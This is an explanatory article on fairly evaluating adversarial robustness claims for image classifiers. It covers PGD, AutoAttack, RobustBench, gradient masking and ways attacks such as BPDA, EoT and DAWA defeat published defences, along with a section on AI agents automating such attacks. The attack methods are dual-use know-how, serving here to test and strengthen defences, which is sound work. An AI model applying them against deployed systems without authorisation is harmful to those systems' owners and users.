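# How to evaluate adversarial robustness claims fairly: attack strength, nearest-neighbour checks and clean accuracy

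## What does a robust accuracy figure claim?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the network errs. The change can be too small for a person to notice and still make the network label a picture of a dog as a cat.

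Researchers have proposed defences against adversarial inputs for more than a decade, but few have lasted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that later work soon refuted most of them, and blamed much of this on the difficulty of evaluating security. Papers usually summarise the evaluation as a single percentage, the robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is usually measured on CIFAR-10. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers.

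### The threat model

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues consider this a scientific requirement as well as a security one, because without a threat model either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would.

On CIFAR-10 the attacker usually wants any wrong label, has full knowledge of the model, and may move each of the 3,072 values up or down by at most 8/255. Image files store a value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually receive it divided by 255. The attacker therefore has eight levels in each direction, about 3% of the range, and may use them on every value at once. Formally, the altered image $x'$ must lie in the L-infinity ball around the original $x$:

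$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d : \max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon\},\qquad \varepsilon=8/255,\quad d=3072.$$

The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value.

The bound is a convention that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, took from earlier work, where it was chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that a simple detector can spot changes of this size so easily that they would rarely succeed in practice. This objection concerns whether an attacker would be caught much more than whether a classifier labels the altered image correctly. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is narrow and matches real threats poorly. They defend it because a model that fails inside the ball will almost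 certainly also fail under more realistic conditions, though success inside the ball does not guarantee robustness outside it.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Let $f$ be a classifier and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ the test images with their correct labels. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy, which papers also call standard or natural accuracy, is

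$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

and robust accuracy is

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \min_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

An image counts towards $R$ only if the classifier classifies every point in the ball correctly. The unaltered image $x_i$ is one of those points, so the minimum cannot exceed the value at $x_i$. Summing over the test set gives $R\le C$.

The argument assumes a deterministic model. A randomised model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so an evaluator who measures $C$ on one run and $R$ on another could find $R$ above $C$ by chance. Croce and colleagues note that even the definition of robust accuracy changes for such models.

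The gap between $C$ and $R$ can be very large. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network with no defence has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

The minimum also makes $R$ hard to measure. Clean accuracy takes one run of the model per image. For $R$, even an attacker who keeps to whole levels has 17 choices for a typical value, which gives about $17^{3072}$, or $10^{3780}$, candidates per image. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Croce and colleagues report that computing $R$ exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no fast exact method is known.

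Evaluators therefore search for adversarial examples with an attack, an algorithm that looks for a bad point in the ball. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm the error by running the model on that point. If it finds none, a bad point may still exist, so the share of images on which an attack $A$ fails to produce an error, $\hat R_A$, is an upper bound: $R\le\hat R_A$.

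An example in RobustBench's documentation shows how a better attack can lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Without an attack, the model classifies 46 of 50 test images correctly. The same model still classifies 29 of the 50 (58%) correctly under a basic attack, and 27 (54%) under a better one.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no point in the ball changes the label, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound on $R$. One five-layer network on the leaderboard has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. Its true $R$ lies between these figures, which differ by 40 test images. Few results are this tight, and achieving this one lowered the network's clean accuracy to only 44.73%. Lower bounds are often far below the true value when the designers did not build certification into the training, so Croce and colleagues record only upper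 bounds as robust accuracy.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Most attacks descend from projected gradient descent (PGD). It relies on the loss $L(x,y)$, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y$; the common choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each value, whether raising it would raise the loss. PGD repeats the update

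$$x^{(k+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y))\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If a value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$, the projection moves it back to the limit, and the clipping keeps the result a valid image. The search starts from either the original or a random point in the ball.

In this example, an attack with a bound of 8 and a step size of 2 has already run for a few steps on an image of three grey pixels. All values are in units of 1/255.

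| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 2 |
| Range within the bound | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | −6 to 10 |
| Current value | 123 | 207 | 1 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.4 | +1.7 | −0.02 |
| After the step | 125 | 209 | −1 |
| After projection | 125 | 208 | −1 |
| After clipping | 125 | 208 | 0 |

Pixel 1 moves freely. Pixel 2 would end nine levels from its original value, so the projection brings it back to eight levels away. Pixel 3 would go below black, so clipping sets it to 0.

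The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient, so the attack tries to move pixel 3 as far as pixel 2, even though pixel 3's gradient is 85 times smaller. This suits the L-infinity ball because, where the loss is nearly linear, moving every value by the full step in the direction that raises the loss increases it more than any other change of the same L-infinity size. The number in a name like PGD-20 is the number of steps.

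### Access and training

PGD needs the gradient, so it requires white-box access, where the attacker knows the architecture and all the parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A transfer attacker prepares adversarial examples on a substitute model, without querying the target, in the hope that they also fool the target. Fenaux and colleagues consider the white-box attacker unrealistic against most deployed systems, whose owners keep the parameters secret. Evaluations still assume a white-box attacker because robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse.

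Adversarial training is the defence with the best record. At each training step, the designer attacks the current model, often with a short PGD run, and then updates the model's parameters to classify the resulting images correctly. The best-known early model of this kind, published in 2018, has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of at most 44.04%. Croce and Hein (2020) compared dozens of defences in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and the most robust were variations on adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it.

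### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every paper picks its own attack, the upper bounds are not comparable. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed suite, AutoAttack, which leaves the evaluator no settings to tune. It has four parts:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy and sets its own step size. It starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, halves it when too few recent steps have raised the loss, and then resumes from the best point so far. It runs once, for 100 iterations.
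- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again for nine target classes, instead of the highest loss within the ball.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box random search. It uses no gradients and has 5,000 queries per image.

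The second loss is there because of a weakness in the cross-entropy. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no decision, but it can push the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computed gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has nothing to follow. That is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain nearby. With $z_y$ as the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ as the three highest scores, the untargeted form of the loss is

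$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the correct class has the first score, give −0.5, as do scores of 500, 300 and 100.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Using different attacks matters most on unusual models. One network in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% robust accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. On conventional adversarially trained models, the later attacks may add nothing, as *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found with the complete suite.

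For 48 of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein still present it as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Some results labelled "AutoAttack" also come from shortened runs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used three of AutoAttack's attacks on a fixed quarter of the test images, and estimates that its results are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

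That leaderboard is RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on submitted models. For each entry they record the clean accuracy, the AutoAttack accuracy, the architecture, the venue, any extra training data and a warning if the AutoAttack result may be unreliable. They also list the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. They exclude models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because these features tend to obstruct standard attacks without improving robustness much.

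Which model leads on CIFAR-10 depends on whether models are ranked by the AutoAttack column or the best-known column. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July comparison of robust and ordinary models, names a WideResNet-94-16 with an add-on called MeanSparse as the most robust. This model, a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times the base width, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse, which uses a smooth approximation of the add-on to compute gradients, lowered the robust accuracy to 73.10%.

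On 2 April 2026, the same network without MeanSparse ranked first by best known robust accuracy, at 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust. Its training data included 300 million added synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June, still ranks it first, and Bunzel's July count of 98 robust models, none published after 2024, matches the April leaderboard. MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.57 points has thus become a deficit of 0.61 points. Both models' robust accuracies are upper bounds, so the deficit does not prove that MeanSparse does harm, but there is no longer evidence that it helps.

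### Three rival explanations of a gain

A defence paper typically reports that a new model has a higher measured robust accuracy than a baseline. Write each measured figure as the true value plus an excess, $\hat R=R+s$ with $s\ge0$, where $s$ is the share of images that are vulnerable but that the attack missed. The reported gain is then

$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{base}}=(R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{base}})+(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{base}}).$$

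An attack inflates the last term when it misses more adversarial examples on the new model than on the baseline, as plain AutoAttack did with MeanSparse. This can happen even if the attack is generally strong.

A weak baseline inflates the middle term. The new model may really be more robust than its comparator, but only because the comparator had a smaller network, less data or poorer tuning. The effect can be large. Two leaderboard entries from a single 2023 paper reach 67.31% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images, and 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million. Many claimed gains are much smaller than this 3.38-point difference. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* claims a gain of 0.46 points over the strongest published method for low-compute adversarial training, and takes its baselines from a shared benchmark instead of retraining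 them.

A model can gain robust accuracy by becoming less expressive, even when the attack is strong and the baseline fair. Expressivity is the range of functions that a model can represent, given its architecture and training. A model that responds less to its input in general also responds less to an attacker's changes, so its robust accuracy may rise while it gets somewhat worse at telling images apart. Clean accuracy then tends to fall, though it can fall for other reasons. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports higher AutoAttack accuracy and a modest decrease in clean accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off in adversarial training. Those results are equally consistent with a better defence and with a less responsive model.

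## Why can a defence survive an attack without being robust?

A defence can survive PGD through gradient masking, which means that the gradient the attack follows is zero, random or misleading. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) names this as the most common reason for incorrect robustness claims.

Some defences mask their gradients by design, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call these gradients obfuscated in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, even if it has no component that obviously causes this. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a network trained on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. The network correctly classified 71% of the unaltered images,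 77% of the images FGSM had altered by up to 8/255, and none of those PGD had altered within the same bound. In networks like this, the loss rises steeply next to the original image and then quickly falls again, so FGSM's single long step passes over the adversarial examples that PGD's shorter steps find.

### A zero gradient next to an error

The zero gradient that AutoAttack's DLR loss is meant to avoid can occur at an image very close to one the classifier gets wrong. For example, a classifier might tell dogs from cats by one grey pixel with value $v$, between 0 and 255. Its score for "dog" is $20(125-v)$ and its score for "cat" is $-20(125-v)$, so it answers "dog" below 125 and "cat" above. An image of a dog has $v=120$. The attacker may change the pixel by up to eight levels, so changing it to 126 gives an adversarial example.

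At $v=120$ the scores are 100 and −100. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives "cat" a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\frac{dL}{dv}=40\,p_{\text{cat}}\approx 5.5\times10^{-86}.$$

This gradient is positive, so in exact arithmetic PGD would raise the pixel and succeed. But neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, and the smallest positive 32-bit number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD stays at 120 however many steps it takes. A few random starting points would make the attack succeed in this example, but in an image with 3,072 values, random changes usually cancel out and barely change the scores.

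The remedy is to compute the loss directly from the scores. The difference between the "cat" score and the "dog" score is $40(v-125)$, which has a gradient of 40 everywhere. With a step size of 2, PGD moves $v$ from 120 to 122, then 124, then 126, where the classifier outputs "cat".

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found a gap of this size in a published defence that trains a network to place each image near a fixed centre for its class, then picks the class with the nearest centre. The highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, so saturation explained only part of the apparent robustness. They then dropped the cross-entropy loss and used PGD to move the image directly towards the centre of each wrong class,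 which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

### Steps without a usable gradient

Other defences contain a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, but crossing a threshold changes it abruptly, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call such gradients shattered.

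They attack these defences with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A computer obtains a gradient in two passes: a forward pass calculates the output, and a backward pass works back through the steps to find how the output depends on each input value. BPDA leaves the forward pass as it is and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute on the backward pass only. Suppose that a defence cleans an image with a function $g$ before it passes the result to a classifier $f$. Since cleaning changes the image only a little, $g(x)\approx x$, the attacker can treat $g$ on the backward pass as if it did nothing:

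$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker takes the gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. For thermometer encoding, the substitute is a ramp that rises gradually once the pixel value passes a threshold. Each step is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. But because the forward pass runs the real defence, any error the attack finds is an error of the real defence. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, and the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

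If a randomised defence resizes the image or switches off parts of the network at random, the gradient from one run may not suit the next. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over several random draws before each step.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long chain of calculations, such as a loop that searches for the most plausible clean image. The backward pass multiplies together one factor for each step. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 2 give about $10^{30}$. BPDA avoids the problem by skipping the chain on the backward pass. Alternatively, the attacker can write the image as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged, and search over $z$ without having to differentiate through the loop.

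The attacker can also build a copy of the model without the part that masks the gradient, find adversarial examples on the copy and try them on the full defence. This works well if the two models are nearly identical. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke a defence based on error-correcting codes by removing such a part. The defence combines several networks, each answering a yes-or-no question about the class, and compares the row of answers with a code word for each class. Its implementation passed the answers through a series of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. When the attackers removed these functions and used a loss on the raw scores, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to less than 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted all nine wrong classes, with five random starts for each.

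A separately trained substitute model is much less useful for attacking a defence, even if it has the same architecture. Tramèr and colleagues note that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defence with a claimed robust accuracy of 45% could therefore pass a transfer test even if it had no robustness.

### Parts of the loss that cancel

A gradient that is neither zero nor random can still lead an attack away from every adversarial example. Many attacks maximise the margin loss $z_{\max}-z_y$, the highest wrong score minus the correct score. They can do so by raising the wrong score or lowering the correct one, but the two may require opposite changes to the same pixel. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when one term outweighs the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

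They illustrate this with an input that has a single value. To put numbers on their example, suppose the value is 0 and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Near 0, the correct score falls by 3 for each unit to the right, while the wrong score rises by 1 for each unit to the left. The gradient of the margin (the wrong score minus the correct score) is therefore $3-1=+2$, so PGD moves right. If the correct score then levels off before the wrong score can overtake it, PGD ends at +2 with the input still correctly classified. Further to the left, the wrong score may climb steeply and produce an error at −2, which an attack that followed only the wrong score would have found.

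The margin decomposition attack uses this observation by following only one of the two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then following the full margin. It switches terms from one restart to the next. One defence, Adversarial Interpolation, kept 73.05% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and five restarts, but only 45.07% under margin decomposition. AutoAttack lowered it further, to 36.46%. An ensemble that included the new attack improved on AutoAttack by no more than 0.40 percentage points on any of the 17 models, so imbalanced gradients are mainly a danger for papers that rely on plain PGD.

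Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, a common training technique that assigns some of the target probability to the wrong classes. When they added it to an adversarially trained network, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but under the margin decomposition attack it fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. Testing only with PGD would have shown a gain of almost six points where there was none.

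They also argue that the usual checks for obfuscated gradients miss this kind of masking, but Gomes found that one of those checks catches Adversarial Interpolation. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should reduce any model's accuracy to 0%, but PGD left Adversarial Interpolation at 4%. Feature Scatter, another defence with imbalanced gradients, passed the same check.

### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

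Gradient masking was widespread among defences that had passed peer review. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. The team's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model used in the original paper. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held.

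Some designers had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move a suspicious image back towards more probable ones before classifying it. Its designers thought an attack on the whole system was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA did not need the generative model's gradients, because it could use "do nothing" as a substitute for the model. Another defence randomly resizes and pads its input. Its designers had described an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EoT reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, from 32.8% to 0.0%.

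These results led researchers to start testing defences with adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues define as attacks constructed after the defence is fully specified, using all knowledge of it and restricted only by the threat model. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from the three leading machine-learning conferences, though most of these had already been tested with an adaptive attack.

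Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero, with the stated aim of invalidating the gradient. Its loss jumps between plateaus, so the gradient at any one point describes only a tiny region. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging 20,000 gradients from random points around the image at each of 100 steps.

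The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a bound of 8/255, which Athalye and colleagues round to 0.031.

| Defence | Study | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
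| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Mixup inference blends each input with random other images and averages the results. Its accuracy under attack fell almost exactly to the 42.5% of its underlying model, so the defence itself had added almost no robustness. Thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all made their models less robust. Adversarial training alone gave 47% in the 2018 study, and adding thermometer encoding lowered this by 17 points. This is probably because adversarial training needs a strong attack. If the defence weakens the attack during training, the network isn't trained on the examples that it should learn to resist.

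Tramèr and colleagues claim that the published evaluations gave no good evidence for these techniques, not that the techniques are worthless in every form.

### How dummy classes mislead AutoAttack

AutoAttack appeared in the same year as the study of thirteen defences and made some of these repairs routine. But a fixed suite of attacks uses a fixed definition of error, which may not fit every defence.

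*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a defence of this kind, called DUCAT. DUCAT gives a CIFAR-10 classifier twenty scores instead of ten by pairing each real class $y$ with a dummy class $y+10$. In training, the classifier learns to assign clean images to their real class and adversarial examples to the matching dummy class. In use, it converts any dummy prediction back to the real class, so "dummy dog" counts as "dog".

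AutoAttack tries to make the true class lose to any other class, which it achieves when

$$z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i<0.$$

Suppose that it has altered a picture of a dog so that the score is 3 for "dog", 8 for "dummy dog" and 2 for "cat", with every other class lower. The margin is $3-8=-5$, which looks like a success, but the classifier still answers "dog". Since training made the dummy class the easiest alternative, the attack keeps driving images there and has no incentive to leave. A real error requires that a third class beat both:

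$$\max(z_y,z_{y+10})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+10\}}z_i<0.$$

In the example this margin is $8-2=6$, far from an error.

DAWA lowers the true and the dummy score together. It maximises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for each class:

$$\alpha\,L(x,y)+(1-\alpha)\,L(x,y+10),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+10})}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ shifts towards whichever of the two classes currently has the higher score, and $c$ controls how abruptly it shifts. The attack also rescales the scores to avoid saturation.

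The version of DUCAT built on standard adversarial training has 88.81% clean accuracy and 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, which used 4,900 steps. DAWA lowered the latter by 26.6 points to 32.01% with 100 steps, and to 29.52% with 1,000 steps and several target classes. It also lowered the accuracy of two other versions, from 50.18% to 39.83% and from 57.18% to 31.32%. One figure in the paper gives different values for the first model, 56.80% under AutoAttack and 35.60% under the 100-step attack, but the gap still exceeds 20 points.

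These results refute the claimed robustness, since each new adversarial example is a real error. They are weaker evidence about how well AutoAttack searches. An evaluator could keep only the higher score in each pair and give AutoAttack ten scores instead of twenty. This would correct AutoAttack's margin without changing the classifier's decisions. Yu and colleagues do not compare DAWA with AutoAttack run this way. They found that their own attack is weaker when it switches abruptly between the two classes, which resembles taking the higher score, than when it switches gradually, so merging the scores might close only part of the gap. In either case, the evaluator has to learn how the defence turns scores into an answer before choosing what the attack should optimise.

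### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and each needed a loss designed around its own weak point. Running an attack was already automatic by then. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says, in a comparison with language models, that the best way to break most image defences was for a person to write code and let the code do the rest. The dispute is over whether a machine can also do the person's work of reading the defence, working out why the standard attack fails and writing one that succeeds.

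Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers. The agents were language models that could read files, write programs and run them. For each defence, an agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images within the usual bound. An attack counted as successful if it lowered the model's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy.

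The best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. In the test's four stages, it got 31 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and made a full PGD attack work on 11. It lost the most defences at the first stage, which required running other people's research code, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. The agent also ran into the problem that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind, and never identified a fix when a defence had obfuscated gradients. In one case it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

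An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises with cleaner code, but at most nine of the 51 real ones. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in software engineering, where language models have improved quickly, so results from early 2025 are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that a success in their benchmark does not definitively refute the original defence, because some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned.

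*Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. Those agents could build on working attacks, which is easier than getting an unfamiliar defence to run and finding out why its gradients are useless. The proposed minimum also suits image classifiers, because anyone can check the errors an agent finds. However, an agent that finds no errors may have been stopped by the same masked gradient as PGD.

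## How many model queries should PGD be given?

An attack can also fail because it stops too early. Evaluators measure the effort behind an attack in model queries, where one query is one evaluation of the model on one input, with or without its gradient. "Multi-query PGD" is not an established name for any particular attack. Here it means PGD with many queries per image, which an evaluator can spend in four ways:

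$$N = K\times R\times T\times M.$$

$K$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the number of restarts from different random points, $T$ is the number of wrong classes the attack targets in turn, and $M$ is the number of gradients it averages at each step.

PGD-20 with one start, no target class and one gradient per step uses 20 queries per image. An attack with 400 steps that averages 100 gradients at each step uses 40,000. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the first attack uses 200,000 queries and the second uses 400 million. The attack that broke k-winners-take-all, with 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, could use two million queries on one image.

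$N$ is a maximum, because evaluators usually stop attacking an image once the model misclassifies it. Some papers count forward and backward passes separately, so PGD-20 may count as 20 queries or 40.

### Steps, restarts, targets and gradient samples

More steps let the attack converge, meaning that further steps no longer raise the loss. With a step size of one level, PGD needs eight steps to reach the edge of the ball from the original image and 16 to cross the ball, and it often has to turn back because the gradient changes on the way. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at this bound generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of that size, though they cite one case that needed a million.

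Restarts help when the starting point leads PGD to a poor local maximum. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts work well. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that how much restarts add depends on the model. They searched slices of the space around each image. The slices had only one to six dimensions, so a grid search could cover them. The table shows the share of vulnerable images that each method found, counting an image as vulnerable if any method produced an error.

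| Model | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 runs | PGD, 20 runs | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| k-winners-take-all | 63% | 86% | 91% | 95% |

If each PGD run on the defended model had an independent 63% chance of success on each vulnerable image, ten runs would find $1-0.37^{10}$, or 99.995%, of them. Ten runs actually found 86%, so PGD must keep failing on the same images, and restarts cannot fully make up for a gradient that points the wrong way.

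Targeting each wrong class in turn helps because an untargeted attack may push an image towards a class that never overtakes the correct one. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what AutoAttack's targeted APGD adds to the untargeted version on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one WideResNet-28-10, the share of images misclassified rose from 28.6% to 32.2%, while the average number of passes per image rose from 196 to 1,440.

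Most of this gain probably comes from the change of loss, because AutoAttack's targeted version also replaces the cross-entropy with the DLR loss. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tested the effects of the loss and the targets separately on a network of the same type. Its accuracy was 70.28% under untargeted APGD with the cross-entropy, 68.23% with the DLR loss, and 67.29% when the attack also targeted separate classes. The new loss accounted for about two thirds of the drop and added almost no running time. Adding targets accounted for the rest but took seven times as long.

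Averaging several gradients per step matters for randomised models because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single random draw can often have the wrong sign. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +0.1 on average, but single draws are normally distributed around this with a standard deviation of 1. One draw then has the correct sign only 54% of the time, so PGD would move this pixel almost at random. The average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the correct sign 84% of the time.

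A deterministic model returns the same gradient every time it is queried at the same point. Against such a model, an attack that takes 400 steps with 100 gradient samples per step uses 40,000 queries but is no stronger than one that takes 400 steps with one query each. The total number of queries is therefore a poor measure of attack strength unless the paper also reports the number of steps and samples per step.

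### Has the attack converged?

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack finds more errors. If it does, the original number was too small. They also suggest plotting the success rate against the number of steps, which should level off. But the curve also levels off when an attack is stuck, so neither check can show that the attack works. In the earlier example of the dog and the cat, the computed gradient was zero, so doubling the steps would change nothing.

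Carlini and colleagues argue that there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. A white-box attacker can run the model for as long as they like, so taking ten times as many steps only means waiting longer for each image. This is a reason to doubt designers who justify a short attack as a realistic limit on the attacker.

Computing time is a bigger problem for evaluators, who have to attack thousands of images. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AutoAttack takes about 115 and 177 hours on a single V100 graphics processor for the two CIFAR-10 models that led RobustBench at the time. An evaluator who doesn't have that much time does better to attack fewer images than to take fewer steps. With 1,000 randomly chosen images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error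 is about 1.6 percentage points, and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Stopping the attack early always makes the estimate too high, by an unknown amount.

Adversarial logit pairing shows how large that amount can be. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced this defence, which adds a penalty during training if the network gives different scores to the clean and adversarial versions of the same image. Its designers claimed the best accuracy to date under both white-box and black-box attacks. On ImageNet, with a bound of 16/255 and an attacker who aims at a random wrong class, they claimed 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

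Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the designers' own evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran a standard PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps, which cut accuracy to 0.6% and moved 98.6% of images into the attacker's chosen class. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

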